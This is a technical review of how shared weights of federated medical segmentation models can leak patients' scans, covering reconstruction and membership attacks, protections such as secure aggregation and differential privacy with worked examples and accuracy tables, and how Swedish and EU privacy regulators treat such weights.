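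In another experiment, they used the attack by Buzaglo and colleagues with carefully chosen random starting points. They show five realistic reconstructions, four of which closely matched training images. The fifth looked just as plausible, and only comparing it with the training images showed that it had no close match. Clustering might help separate real images from false ones if different random starts keep leading to the real ones. Repeated results would be less convincing if every search started from the same public CT collection, because they might come from that collection.

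### A particular patient's scan or a typical one

Some methods produce images that are typical of a model's training data without recovering any particular one. In the simplest, the attacker adjusts an image until a classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class. Iurada and colleagues note that this generally gives a prototype of the class, not a training image. In *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, Suhail and Sethi (2024) train an image generator to produce pictures that a classifier labels confidently and still labels the same way after small changes to the pictures. They tested the method on four standard collections of small images and call the results "training-like".

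A typical image can still expose someone if the class contains only one person. In a face recognition system with a class for each employee, each class's typical image is a likeness of that employee. In a contouring network, a label such as "liver" covers every patient. An attacker who recovered a typical CT of a child with a kidney tumour would learn roughly what they could from a textbook. Wynne points out that typical images reveal what kind of data a model was trained on, but for a medical model the hospitals usually publish that anyway.

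A rebuilt scan exposes a patient if it shows something specific to them, such as a missing kidney or an unusual implant, that the attacker couldn't have guessed. To test for this, researchers would have to compare the rebuilt scan with the patient's real scan and with scans of similar patients left out of training. If it resembled all of them equally, it would show only what is typical of such patients, even if it looked realistic.

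### Contouring networks trained on hundreds of scans

In the closest experiments on medical segmentation networks, the attacker had more than the weights. Subbanna, Tuladhar and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Typical Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, trained networks on brain MRI from 20 stroke patients, then tried to rebuild the scans. They rebuilt them accurately for a network that compresses images, but found this much harder for a U-Net that outlined the damaged tissue. According to the University of Calgary's project description, *Vulnerability of deep learning techniques to attacks*, the attacker had the compact internal values that each network computed from the patient's own scan. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have those values, so the experiments don't show what the weights alone reveal.

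Li, Ayache and Delingette consider the 2022 attack unsuitable for U-Nets because links carry detail between the two halves of the network (*Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*, 2025). These links probably don't rule out every attack of this kind. Tian, Liu and colleagues recovered most of the training images from a ResNet, which also has links that skip layers, though of a different type (*Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

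A similar formula can also hold without the original conditions. Many projects use weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero with a strength $\mu$. If training continues until the weights stop changing, this pull exactly balances the average gradient of the loss:

$$w = -\frac{1}{\mu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

This would apply to a U-Net too. But contouring projects usually stop training after a fixed number of epochs, and training on random patches keeps changing the gradient, so the balance would be only approximate. Nobody has shown whether it would be close enough to recover a scan.

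#### Are there enough weights?

A CT scan with 100 slices of 512 × 512 pixels has about 26 million voxels. At that size, the 220 training scans from Utrecht and Heidelberg would contain 5.8 billion values. If the contouring network had 30 million weights, slightly more than the U-Net that Raggio and colleagues used for synthetic CT, there would be about 190 unknown values per weight. The outlines drawn on the scans would be unknown too. An attacker therefore could not recover an exact copy of all the scans from the equations alone.

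A rough copy of each scan might still be recoverable. In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a simple type of network, the number of weights needed for recovery depends on how many independent numbers describe the images, not on how many pixels they have. Thirty million weights divided among 220 scans is about 136,000 per scan. At one weight per value, that is enough for a grid of 51 × 51 × 51 values. If the grid covered a 40 cm cube, each value would represent a cube about 8 mm wide, which could be small enough to show a missing kidney. At ten weights per value, the ratio Iurada and colleagues used to recover all their photographs, the cubes would be about 17 mm wide.

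This estimate doesn't show that such a recovery is possible. It applies a result for very simple networks to a much more complicated one, and it assumes that the weights contain as much usable information as their number allows. The same calculation is more worrying for small projects, because a model trained on 10 scans instead of 220 would have 22 times as many weights per scan.

#### When the attacker also has the starting weights

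Some attacks need the weights from before training as well as the finished ones. Tian and colleagues simulate training to search for a training set that would turn the starting weights into the finished ones. Tansley and colleagues also use both sets of weights. An attacker often won't have the starting weights if a hospital began from random weights and didn't keep or publish them.

The weights from before and after training on a hospital's scans are easier to get when hospitals build on each other's models. Anyone with both the Erlangen model and Zurich's later version has them for Zurich's scans. The same applies if a hospital adapts a published model to its own patients and then shares the result. The difference between the two models' weights is in effect one very large update.

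A full simulation would be slow for a contouring network, because 1,000 epochs would take about 47 hours at Heidelberg's speed and the attacker would have to repeat them many times. Hospitals that adapt an existing model may train for far fewer epochs, which would shorten the simulation.

The most informative test would be to try recovering scans from a 3D network that a hospital had adapted from public weights using a handful of scans of a rare cancer. None of the studies described here tried this. Even if the attack failed, the weights could still reveal whose scans were used in training, since membership tests have already worked on finished U-Nets.

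All these attacks assume that the hospital trained its model honestly, but Li, Ayache and Delingette showed that an insider could hide patients' images in a working segmentation model before exporting it.

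## Which protections work, and what do they cost?

No single measure protects patients from everyone who may see the weights. Secure aggregation and encryption hide each hospital's update from the server with little or no loss of accuracy, but they don't limit what the finished model can reveal. Differential privacy does, but the noise it adds can make a model useless for outlining small tumours when there are few training scans. Ordinary training choices can make some attacks harder with less loss of accuracy, but they don't guarantee privacy.

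### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the hospitals' updates without being able to read any of them. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask disappears from the total. If $x_k$ is hospital $k$'s number and $m_{jk}$ is the mask that hospitals $j$ and $k$ share, hospital $k$ sends

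$$y_k = x_k + \sum_{j>k} m_{kj} - \sum_{j<k} m_{jk}$$

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have the values 0.40, 0.60 and 0.50 for one weight. They first turn these into the whole numbers 40, 60 and 50. All sums wrap around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12. Each pair of hospitals shares a mask, which is 700 for A and B, 250 for A and C, and 900 for B and C.

| Hospital | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
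| A | 40 + 700 + 250 | 990 |
| B | 60 − 700 + 900 | 260 |
| C | 50 − 250 − 900 = −1,100 | 900 |

The server adds 990, 260 and 900 to get 2,150, which wraps around to 150. That is the sum of 40, 60 and 50, so the average is 0.50. The server can't learn anything about A's value from 990 alone, because a random mask makes every result from 0 to 999 equally likely. To give larger hospitals more influence, every hospital can multiply its weights by its number of scans before masking them.

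A real network needs a new mask for every weight in every round. In *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022), each pair of hospitals sets up one shared key and calculates its masks from the key and the round number, so they don't have to exchange every mask.

If a hospital loses its connection partway through a round, its partners' masks no longer cancel. Brännvall, Linge and Östman describe the usual solution in *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*. Each hospital splits the seeds that generate its masks into shares and gives one share to each partner. If a hospital drops out, an agreed number of its partners can combine their shares so the server can remove the leftover masks. Secure aggregation therefore needs more communication than the other methods they discuss. Converting weights to whole numbers also requires rounding, and too small a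 range loses information.

Secure aggregation stops the server, and anyone who reads the server's files, from examining one hospital's update. When Raggio and colleagues turned it on, their membership test fell from near-perfect to mostly near chance. But secure aggregation does not protect the finished model, because the server still obtains the same average, apart from rounding. The model therefore has the same weights and leaks the same information to whoever receives it.

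#### Two hospitals are too few

With only two hospitals, secure aggregation doesn't protect them from each other, because each can still subtract its own weights from the average. In the Utrecht and Heidelberg example, Utrecht can use the average of 0.4445, its own value of 0.40 and the numbers of training scans (171 and 49) to calculate

$$\frac{220 \times 0.4445 - 171 \times 0.40}{49} = 0.60$$

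which is Heidelberg's value. Masks would have hidden it from an independent server, but the server in that project was inside the Utrecht hospital's network.

With three hospitals, each can calculate only the combined update of the other two, but if two of them share what they know, they can work out the third's. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks* (2026) therefore states its main result for three or more users and allows no collusion when there are exactly three. For larger groups, *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026) proves that a server colluding with some hospitals learns only the sum of the other hospitals' updates, so the protection weakens as fewer honest hospitals contribute to that sum.

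A dishonest server can also reduce the sum to one hospital's update by altering the other hospitals' models so that they contribute nothing. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes letting the server unmask the total for a weight only if a minimum number of honest participants sent a nonzero value for it. This blocks the simplest version of the attack, though a server might get around it by making the other hospitals send tiny values instead of zeros.

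#### Hidden updates can hide mistakes

A server that can't read individual updates has no way to check them. If a software fault changed one hospital's value in the example from 50 to 500, the server would receive only a total of 600 instead of 150 and couldn't identify which hospital was responsible. It also couldn't use the median instead of the average, because the median requires the separate values.

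The partners can still notice that the shared model has got worse, and each hospital can report how well the model does on its own patients. Pati and colleagues found the faulty outlines at Site 48 from such scores. But low scores may only mean that a hospital's patients are unusual. The server could try leaving out one hospital at a time, but if the others sent the same updates again, subtracting one total from the other would reveal the missing hospital's update. Hospitals that hide their updates therefore need to check scans and outlines more carefully before training begins.

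### Adding up encrypted updates

With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add numbers while they are encrypted. Each hospital encrypts its update with a public key, a server or partner adds the encrypted updates, and only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt the total.

Brännvall and colleagues designed such a system with Swedish healthcare in mind. One partner holds the secret key, and the others add their encrypted updates in stages so that the key holder receives only the total. This works only if nobody passes the key holder a single hospital's encrypted update. The researchers point out that it doesn't prevent subtraction either.

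The method was tested on a network that classifies photographs of skin, with up to 16 simulated hospitals. The hospitals trained only the last layer, which had 3,591 weights. With CKKS, the encryption scheme that suited this network better, accuracy was practically the same as without encryption. Encrypting an update took about 8 milliseconds and increased the file size from 92 to 162 kilobytes. Another scheme lowered accuracy when used with a small key.

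They estimate that, for all 11.5 million weights of the network, adding two updates would take 3.4 seconds and each file would be almost 460 megabytes. At the same size per weight, a contouring network with 30 million weights would need about 1.2 gigabytes per update. Over 200 exchanges, the number in the Utrecht and Heidelberg project, each hospital would upload about 240 gigabytes. Encrypting one update would take about a minute, compared with Heidelberg's 14 minutes of training between exchanges. These upload sizes and encryption times look manageable for a few hospitals with fast connections.

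### Trusting a separate server

Hospitals can also restrict access to the machine that averages their models. For their 12-hospital lung tumour project, Choudhury and colleagues separated this machine from the server that coordinates the work. The averaging machine holds no patient data, sits behind a firewall and accepts a hospital's model only with a digital pass that changes every round. The coordinating server stores the final model but none of the intermediate ones, so researchers who log in to it can't examine any individual hospital's weights.

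The "secure aggregation server" doesn't use masks to hide the hospitals' models. It has to read each model to calculate the average, so the hospitals must trust whoever administers it. In return, they lose no accuracy and avoid the overhead of encryption. The server could also compare the models and reject a faulty one.

Special processors can reduce the need for trust by preventing even the computer's administrator from accessing a program's memory. Bello and colleagues note that this protection requires particular hardware and is still vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes.

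### What differential privacy promises

None of these methods changes the finished model. Differential privacy does, by adding random noise so that no single record can have much effect on the result. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $A$ be the training procedure. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

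$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The number $\varepsilon$, called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely any result can become because of one record. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection. $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Without $\delta$, the definition limits what an attacker can learn about whether a record was in the training data:

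$$\text{odds after seeing the model} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{odds before}$$

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a child's scan was in the training data, or odds of 1 to 99. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the odds can grow by a factor of at most 2.72, to about 0.027, which is a probability of about 2.7%. At $\varepsilon = 8$, they can grow by a factor of up to 2,981, to about 30, or a probability of about 97%. These are upper limits, and a real attack may learn much less. But a hospital that chooses $\varepsilon = 8$ has no mathematical guarantee that an attacker will remain unsure.

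Even with a smaller budget of $\varepsilon = 2.2$, a method can satisfy the definition and still reveal 90% of the answers. *SoK* (2026), a study of reconstruction from artificial tables of personal data, gives the example of a hospital that publishes each patient's answer to a yes-or-no question but deliberately gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A published "yes" is then nine times as likely if the true answer is yes as if it is no, and $e^{2.2}$ is about 9.

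### How training adds the noise

The standard method is called DP-SGD. In every training step, the hospital calculates a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ records in the batch. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, which researchers call clipping, then adds random noise to the sum:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{B}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right]$$

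For example, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5. With a limit of 1, clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Clipping limits how far even a very unusual scan can move the weights, and the noise, of strength $\sigma$, then hides a movement of that size.

In a large network, the noise added to each weight can be much larger than that weight's share of the gradient. If a clipped gradient of length 1 is spread evenly over 30 million weights, each weight's share is about 0.0002. With $\sigma = 1$ and a batch of two, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5, more than 2,000 times as large. Training can still work because the noise partly averages out over many steps while the useful changes add up.

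Every training step uses some of the privacy budget, and a step uses more when the batch contains a larger share of the training data. A small hospital therefore needs more noise than a large one for the same $\varepsilon$ (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2024, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*). Training on a small dataset also often takes more passes, which adds steps.

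If each hospital runs DP-SGD itself, the noise protects its records from the server, the other hospitals and anyone who later obtains the model. The hospital has to choose its own noise level and clipping limit, because a dishonest server could choose settings that protect nobody. A trusted server can instead add noise once, after averaging. This usually takes less noise, but the server still sees every hospital's update without noise.

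Each hospital can add less noise if secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of their updates. If four hospitals each add noise with half the required standard deviation, the noise in the sum has the full standard deviation. But if three of them subtract their own updates and noise from the sum, the fourth hospital's update is protected only by its own noise, which has half the required standard deviation.

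### Protecting a slice is not protecting a patient

A differential privacy guarantee covers one record, and researchers decide what counts as a record. For a network trained on 2D images, it is often a single slice, and a CT scan may have a hundred slices. If a patient contributes $k$ slices, the limit for the whole patient can be as weak as $k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ per slice, eight slices can weaken the patient's limit to 8. At that limit, someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the patient's scans were in the training data could become 97% sure.

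Ziller and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one of their datasets, RadImageNet. They calculated the guarantee per image, although some patients had contributed several images and nobody had recorded which ones came from the same patient. The problem also affects 3D contouring, where one scan can supply dozens of records if a team counts each random patch as one. Even counting whole scans isn't enough when some children have two scans.

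To protect patients, a hospital has to treat all of a patient's scans as one record and clip their combined gradient. If a contouring project reports $\varepsilon$ without defining a record, readers can't tell how well it protects patients.

Differential privacy can also protect a hospital's entire contribution, which covers all its patients at once, but this is hard in a small federation. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) protected individual records instead because, with only five participants in each round, protecting whole participants would have made $\varepsilon$ too large to be useful.

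### What the noise costs in accuracy

How much the noise reduces performance depends on the task and above all on the amount of data. In the mortality study, which used tables of clinical measurements, adding noise lowered the AUC only from 0.898 to 0.896. *Private, fair and accurate* (2023) trained a network on 153,502 chest X-rays. Its average AUC was 0.897 without noise, 0.874 at $\varepsilon = 7.89$ and 0.850 at $\varepsilon = 1.06$.

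Outlining small structures from few scans is much harder. Ziller and colleagues trained a U-Net on a public collection of 131 CT scans to outline the liver and its tumours. The table gives average Dice scores, and its last two columns show the share of images that an all-powerful attacker could in theory reconstruct and the share that a real attack recovered.

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Liver | Tumour | Theoretical limit on reconstruction | Recovered by a real attack |
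|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.428 | 0.010 | 1.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.747 | 0.030 | 18.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.791 | 0.056 | 74.2% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 0.912 | 0.297 | 100% | 0% |
| No noise | 0.916 | 0.284 | 100% | 100% |

At the privacy budgets researchers normally use, the tumour outlines were worthless. Outlines of the liver, which is large and easy to find, scored 0.747 at $\varepsilon = 8$, far below the 0.916 without noise. The tumour model was poor even without noise, so we can't tell from this experiment how much noise would degrade a good one. These were also single models trained on all the data, not federated ones.

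Khan, Lehtonen and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Weighted Aggregation with Global Differential Privacy for Federated Brain Lesion Segmentation*, tested noise in a simulated federation. They used MRI scans of 1,251 brain tumour patients from 33 institutions. In each of 20 rounds, six institutions trained the model, and a trusted server clipped their updates, averaged them and added noise. The record was an institution's whole contribution. The server set the standard deviation of the noise to

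$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta f}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

where $\Delta f$ is how far one institution could move the average. With $\delta = 0.00001$, this gives $4.84\,\Delta f$ at $\varepsilon = 1$ and a tenth of that at $\varepsilon = 10$.

| Tumour label | No noise | $\varepsilon = 10$ per round | $\varepsilon = 1$ per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 0.669 | 0.676 | 0.636 |
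| Label 2 | 0.685 | 0.687 | 0.531 |
| Label 4 | 0.790 | 0.796 | 0.527 |

The table keeps the label numbers because the paper names the tumour regions inconsistently. Khan and colleagues describe the loss at $\varepsilon = 1$ as roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, but their results show losses of 3, 15 and 26 points. They compare the loss with the disagreement between experts and suggest that the model might still be useful for research. A model that scores 0.53 where it could have scored 0.79 would save a radiotherapy department little time.

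The protection is also weaker than $\varepsilon = 1$ suggests. Privacy budgets add up over rounds, so by the simplest calculation 20 rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ total 20, and 20 rounds at $\varepsilon = 10$ total 200. More precise accounting would lower these totals, but they cover only one block of the network's weights, and the network has 95 layers. Khan and colleagues also estimated $\Delta f$ from a simulated change to one update, which doesn't rule out a larger change. The scores at $\varepsilon = 10$ are close to those without noise, but that setting gives hardly any formal protection.

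*FedOnco-Bench* (2025) added noise with DP-SGD while training networks to outline tumours on artificial CT scans. The Dice score fell from 0.85 to 0.79. The study reports that the membership risk fell from an AUC of about 0.7 to about 0.25 and treats this as a success. If 0.25 is also an AUC, the risk is no lower than before, because an attacker who reversed every prediction would reach 0.75.

Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, explain such losses mathematically. As a model approaches its best weights, the true gradient shrinks but the noise doesn't. At a fixed learning rate, the noise keeps disturbing the weights, so the result is worse however long training runs.

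### The case for a very large budget

Ziller and colleagues argue that hospitals can protect patients' scans without making the model's outlines useless. The usual theory assumes an attacker who already has the scan and needs only one bit of information, whether it was used in training. They consider that attack of little practical relevance and think patients worry more about someone reconstructing a scan, which requires far more information and is therefore easier to prevent.

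To test this, they simulated a dishonest server that inserted extra layers into the network and forced hospitals to train on one image at a time. Without noise, the attack recovered nearly every image. With noise at $\varepsilon$ = 1 billion, it recovered none, and the liver and tumour scores did not differ significantly from those without noise. They conclude that "not using DP at all is negligent" when training on sensitive data.

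The noise did stop that attack, but the formal guarantee at this budget rules nothing out, because the limit in their own table is 100%. They acknowledge that future attacks could come closer to the limit and warn against using arbitrarily large budgets. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes a broader objection from the inventors of differential privacy, that a large $\varepsilon$ can allow "a form of privacy theatre". *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) adds that even with a small positive budget, the protection comes from the noise actually added, so someone has to test it afterwards.

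Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) give a more precise answer in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*. They considered an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to reconstruct it. They measured the privacy budget on a related scale, $\rho$, where a value of about 1 corresponds to $\varepsilon = 8$. For typical data with $d$ independent values per record, they proved that no attack can reconstruct the record accurately if $\rho$ is far below $d$. For linear regression, they also found a simple attack that succeeds once $\rho$ is far above $d$.

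This partly supports Ziller and colleagues, because budgets much larger than usual can prevent reconstruction. It also suggests that a budget of one billion is too large. A CT scan with 100 slices has about 26 million voxels. For a budget of one billion, $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ are roughly equal, so the budget is nearly 40 times the number of voxels. The real threshold is probably much lower, since neighbouring voxels resemble each other and all patients share the same basic anatomy. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues show that the threshold falls to the number of independent values needed to describe the data. Their attack doesn't carry over directly to a U-Net, but a hospital relying on a large budget would need to estimate that number.

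The same reasoning helps explain why tables are harder to protect than images, since a record with a few columns contains much less to reconstruct than a scan. *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests* (2025) partly reconstructed records from a model trained on tables even at $\varepsilon = 1$ or 5.

A large budget is a reasonable extra defence against reconstruction when the alternative is no noise. It doesn't protect membership, which becomes vulnerable at far smaller budgets. *SoK* found that reconstruction soon stopped improving as the budget grew, but membership tests on some of the same methods kept improving up to $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$. The argument for large budgets is therefore weakest for rare cancers, where membership reveals the diagnosis and hospitals have the most reason to work together.

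### Cheaper measures

#### Larger batches and more local training

Hospitals can make reconstruction harder by putting more images into each update. Ziller and colleagues tested an attack by a dishonest server. When the server couldn't control the batch size and each batch held 3,328 images from RadImageNet, the attack recovered fewer than 5% of the images, even without added noise. Batches of that size don't fit in memory for 3D scans, so contouring projects have to rely on many training steps between exchanges. According to Hatamizadeh and colleagues, extra steps also make it harder for an attacker to estimate the normalisation statistics that guide the reconstruction.

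Training longer between exchanges makes the hospitals' models drift further apart and gives little protection against membership tests. In the experiment by Raggio and colleagues, each update already reflected a full pass through a hospital's training data, and the server could still detect membership.

#### Sharing only part of the model

A hospital can keep some layers private or leave most of a public network unchanged. In the skin experiment by Brännvall and colleagues, the hospitals trained and shared 3,591 of 11.5 million weights, fewer than one weight for every two training images. Training so few weights leaves little room to store images, but it also limits what the network can learn. A contouring network may need to adapt more than its last layer.

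Sharing fewer weights isn't automatically safer. The last layer of a classifier usually works like the single neuron with two pixels. If an update comes from one image, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the exact features the network extracted from that image. Oz and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from finished classifiers trained on such features.

Hospitals can also prune their updates, sending only the largest changes and replacing the rest with zeros. Ren and Zhang note that many defences of this kind struggle once attackers adapt to them. Their method adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, so training still moves in a useful direction. They tested it against gradient inversion on photographs and chest X-rays. But it keeps a fixed cosine similarity between the altered gradient and the real one, and the strongest membership test in radiotherapy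 measured cosine similarity. A hospital would need to check whether such an update still reveals who took part.

#### Withholding normalisation statistics

Each hospital can keep its batch normalisation averages private, or the partners can choose a network that doesn't store any, such as a standard nnU-Net. If the hospitals keep their averages private, each ends up with a slightly different model, and a hospital that joins later has to calculate its own.

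Keeping normalisation layers local removes a useful clue for reconstructing scans, but the remaining weights still contain evidence of which scans were used in training. In *FedOnco-Bench*, models trained with FedBN, which keeps these layers local, leaked membership about as much as models trained with ordinary federated averaging, with AUCs around 0.7.

### Testing a model before release

Hospitals can test a model for leaks by attacking it themselves before they publish it. They need scans from patients who took part and from similar patients at the same hospitals who didn't, with all of each patient's scans in the same group. They then run membership tests and record how many participants the tests detect at a low false-alarm rate. They can also try to rebuild scans from the model and compare the results with both groups. Before sending an update, a hospital can use Hatamizadeh and colleagues'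 leakage measure to estimate how much the update reveals.

The results can also disprove a claimed privacy budget. Ignoring $\delta$, a test that detects a share $t$ of participants and wrongly flags a share $f$ of others means that

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{t}{f}$$

The attack on the image generator MedVAR detected 3.54% of training images at a false alarm rate of 1%, so the privacy budget for a single image was at least $\ln 3.54$, or about 1.26, allowing for chance variation. A failed attack proves much less, because someone may find a better one after the model is released.

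Small projects are difficult to test for leaks. With 100 patients who didn't take part, a false alarm rate of 1% means one patient wrongly identified as a participant, and a hospital with only four spare patients can't measure a rate that low. Setting more patients aside for testing leaves fewer for training. If the test finds a leak, the partners can add noise, train for fewer epochs or restrict who receives the weights.

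Hospitals might, for example, let one hospital run the model for everyone. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the others would have to send it their patients' scans, although they could encrypt the scans first. Users would see only the outlines, which give attackers less information than the weights do, but membership tests on outlines alone have also done better than guessing.

### Which observer each protection stops

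The table assumes at least three hospitals. With two, each can recover the other's update by subtraction unless the update contains noise.

| Protection | Server | Partner hospital | Someone with the finished model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Sees only the sum, unless it alters the model or colludes with enough partners | Sees only the average | No protection | More communication; nobody can inspect a single update |
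| Homomorphic encryption | Sees only encrypted updates, unless it obtains the key | Sees only the average, unless the key holder obtains single updates | No protection | Larger files, more computing and a key to guard |
| Trusted averaging server | Its administrator can still read updates | Sees only the average | No protection | Trust in the operator |
| DP-SGD at each hospital | Protects records within the limit set by $\varepsilon$ | Same limit | Same limit | Worse outlines, especially of small structures from few scans |
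| Noise added by the server | No protection | Protects within the limit set by $\varepsilon$ | Same limit | Some accuracy, and trust in the server |
| Larger batches and more local steps | Makes reconstruction harder; membership can still leak | Makes reconstruction harder | No reliable protection | Memory, and more drift between hospitals |
| Sharing part of the model | Hides only the private layers | Hides only the private layers | Depends on which layers the hospitals release | Less shared learning |
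| Withholding normalisation statistics | Makes reconstruction harder; membership can still leak | Makes reconstruction harder | Removes one clue if the released model omits them too | A different model at each hospital |
| Leakage test before release | No protection | No protection | Can warn of a leak but can't rule one out | Spare patients and staff time |

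## Does data protection law treat shared weights as patient data?

In the EU, weights count as patient data unless it is very unlikely that anyone could use them to learn something about a patient. Regulators judge this model by model. Sweden's privacy authority examined a plan for two healthcare providers to exchange weights and concluded that the exchange could disclose patient data. US health privacy rules don't mention weights, but they include a similar risk test.

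The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If weights are personal data, a hospital needs a legal basis before disclosing them to a partner, just as it would for scans. Because the weights concern health, the hospital must also meet one of a short list of exceptions to the GDPR's general ban on processing health data. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to them.

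Many projects assume that the weights are anonymous, as did the ethics committees that waived consent for the German heart CT project.

### The Swedish heart failure pilot

Region Halland, which runs public healthcare in part of south-west Sweden, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg wanted to predict which heart failure patients would be readmitted within 30 days. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported them. In autumn 2022 they took the plan to the privacy authority, IMY, as its first "regulatory sandbox", a series of workshops in which the authority advises on a project before it starts. IMY published the conclusions in *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023).

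The model would use facts such as a patient's sex, age and length of stay, not scans. The providers would exchange its weights through a central server. They set up a trial of this but used no real patient data.

Together with IMY, they chose three legal questions:

1. May each provider train the model on its own patients' data?
2. Does exchanging the weights disclose personal data to the other provider?
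3. If it does, is there a legal basis for the disclosure?

#### Training on a provider's own patients

IMY cautiously answered yes to the first question. A public body may process personal data for a task in the public interest, but EU or national law must establish that task. Sweden's Patient Data Act lets healthcare providers use patient data to develop and assure the quality of their services.

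It wasn't obvious that quality work included building an AI model. The legislative papers behind the related duty in Swedish healthcare law date from the mid-1990s and describe work such as tracking infections and repeat operations. IMY read them as describing how people did quality work at the time, not as ruling out newer methods. The National Board of Health and Welfare favoured the same reading.

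IMY did not examine whether the model needed all the data, how the providers should inform patients, or who would be legally responsible for the central server.

#### Whether the weights disclose patient data

The providers told IMY that a local model might "remember" the records it trained on. IMY considered two attacks that a partner could attempt using the shared model and its own patients' data.

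In the first, membership inference, the partner uses a shadow model to test whether a particular person, such as a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB, was among the heart failure patients. If there are only two providers, a detected patient who isn't in the partner's own records probably comes from the other provider's.

In the second attack, model inversion, the partner invents a record and changes it step by step until the model predicts readmission with near certainty. IMY's report treats the final record as a probable member of the training data. This is doubtful, because the search may produce only a record typical of high-risk patients. The membership attack therefore supports IMY's conclusion better.

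Nobody measured how well either attack worked. The providers estimated that an attacker would have to act deliberately, would need expertise in federated learning and a couple of weeks, and might still fail. IMY nevertheless couldn't rule out that each provider would gain access to the other's patient data. It therefore considered that they would be disclosing personal data when they combined their weights.

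IMY stressed that this conclusion doesn't apply to every form of federated learning. It suggested ways to reduce the risk, including simpler models, less training and differential privacy, but the pilot didn't investigate them.

#### Whether the law allows the disclosure

The third question had no clear answer. IMY read the Patient Data Act's rule on quality work as covering a provider's own services. The providers could argue that they needed each other's data to improve those services, but IMY was unsure whether the rule also covered sending data out.

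Another law requires public authorities to give each other information on request unless it is secret, as patient data generally are. IMY didn't assess whether any exception to secrecy applied or whether the receiving provider would have a legal basis for using the data, so the providers had no confirmed basis for the disclosure.

### What followed the pilot

Valadi and colleagues, whose experiments found that many modern networks resist gradient inversion, cite the pilot as a case where fear of such attacks held back a useful project. They write that the project "was not extended" as a result of IMY's conclusion. IMY's report can't confirm this, because it dates from March 2023, soon after the workshops ended. It doesn't forbid the project, and it records that the participants found the guidance valuable. AI Sweden's web page about the pilot, *Regulatory Pilot Testbed*, doesn't mention a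 continuation. The claim may come from direct knowledge, since one of the study's co-authors works at AI Sweden.

The pilot led to further research. AI Sweden's *Five years information driven healthcare* names the LeakPro project as a successor, and Valadi and colleagues published their attack code under that name. Brännvall and colleagues tested encryption and the addition of noise in response to the problems IMY had identified.

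Valadi and colleagues also write that Sweden's regulatory position has since shifted towards treating federated learning as a way to share data responsibly. Their source is a government inquiry, not IMY. The inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, published *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* in June 2026, which recommends that public bodies use privacy-enhancing techniques more.

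But the inquiry, citing IMY's report, also says that sharing a model can mean sharing personal data. It notes that the pilot didn't combine federated learning with other protections, which might have changed the conclusion. IMY had already left that possibility open in 2023. The inquiry is evidence of more political support for the technique, but not of a change in IMY's legal view.

Norway's privacy authority was more reassuring about a similar plan in 2022. According to the Swedish inquiry, banks would take turns training a model, as in weight transfer, to detect money laundering, and would check it for leaks after each turn. The authority judged the risk of someone recreating personal data from the models to be low, but hard to assess because the technique was new.

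### The European test for an anonymous model

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national privacy authorities, set out a common test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). Ireland's authority had asked whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The Board answered that it doesn't always, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

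A model counts as anonymous only if both of these are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

- Someone extracts personal data about that person from the model itself.
- Someone obtains such data, deliberately or by accident, by using the model.

Authorities must consider all the means the hospital or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify patients. Which means are likely depends on cost, time, the available technology and what else an attacker might know. The Board accepts that a model open only to employees may need less testing than one that anybody can download.

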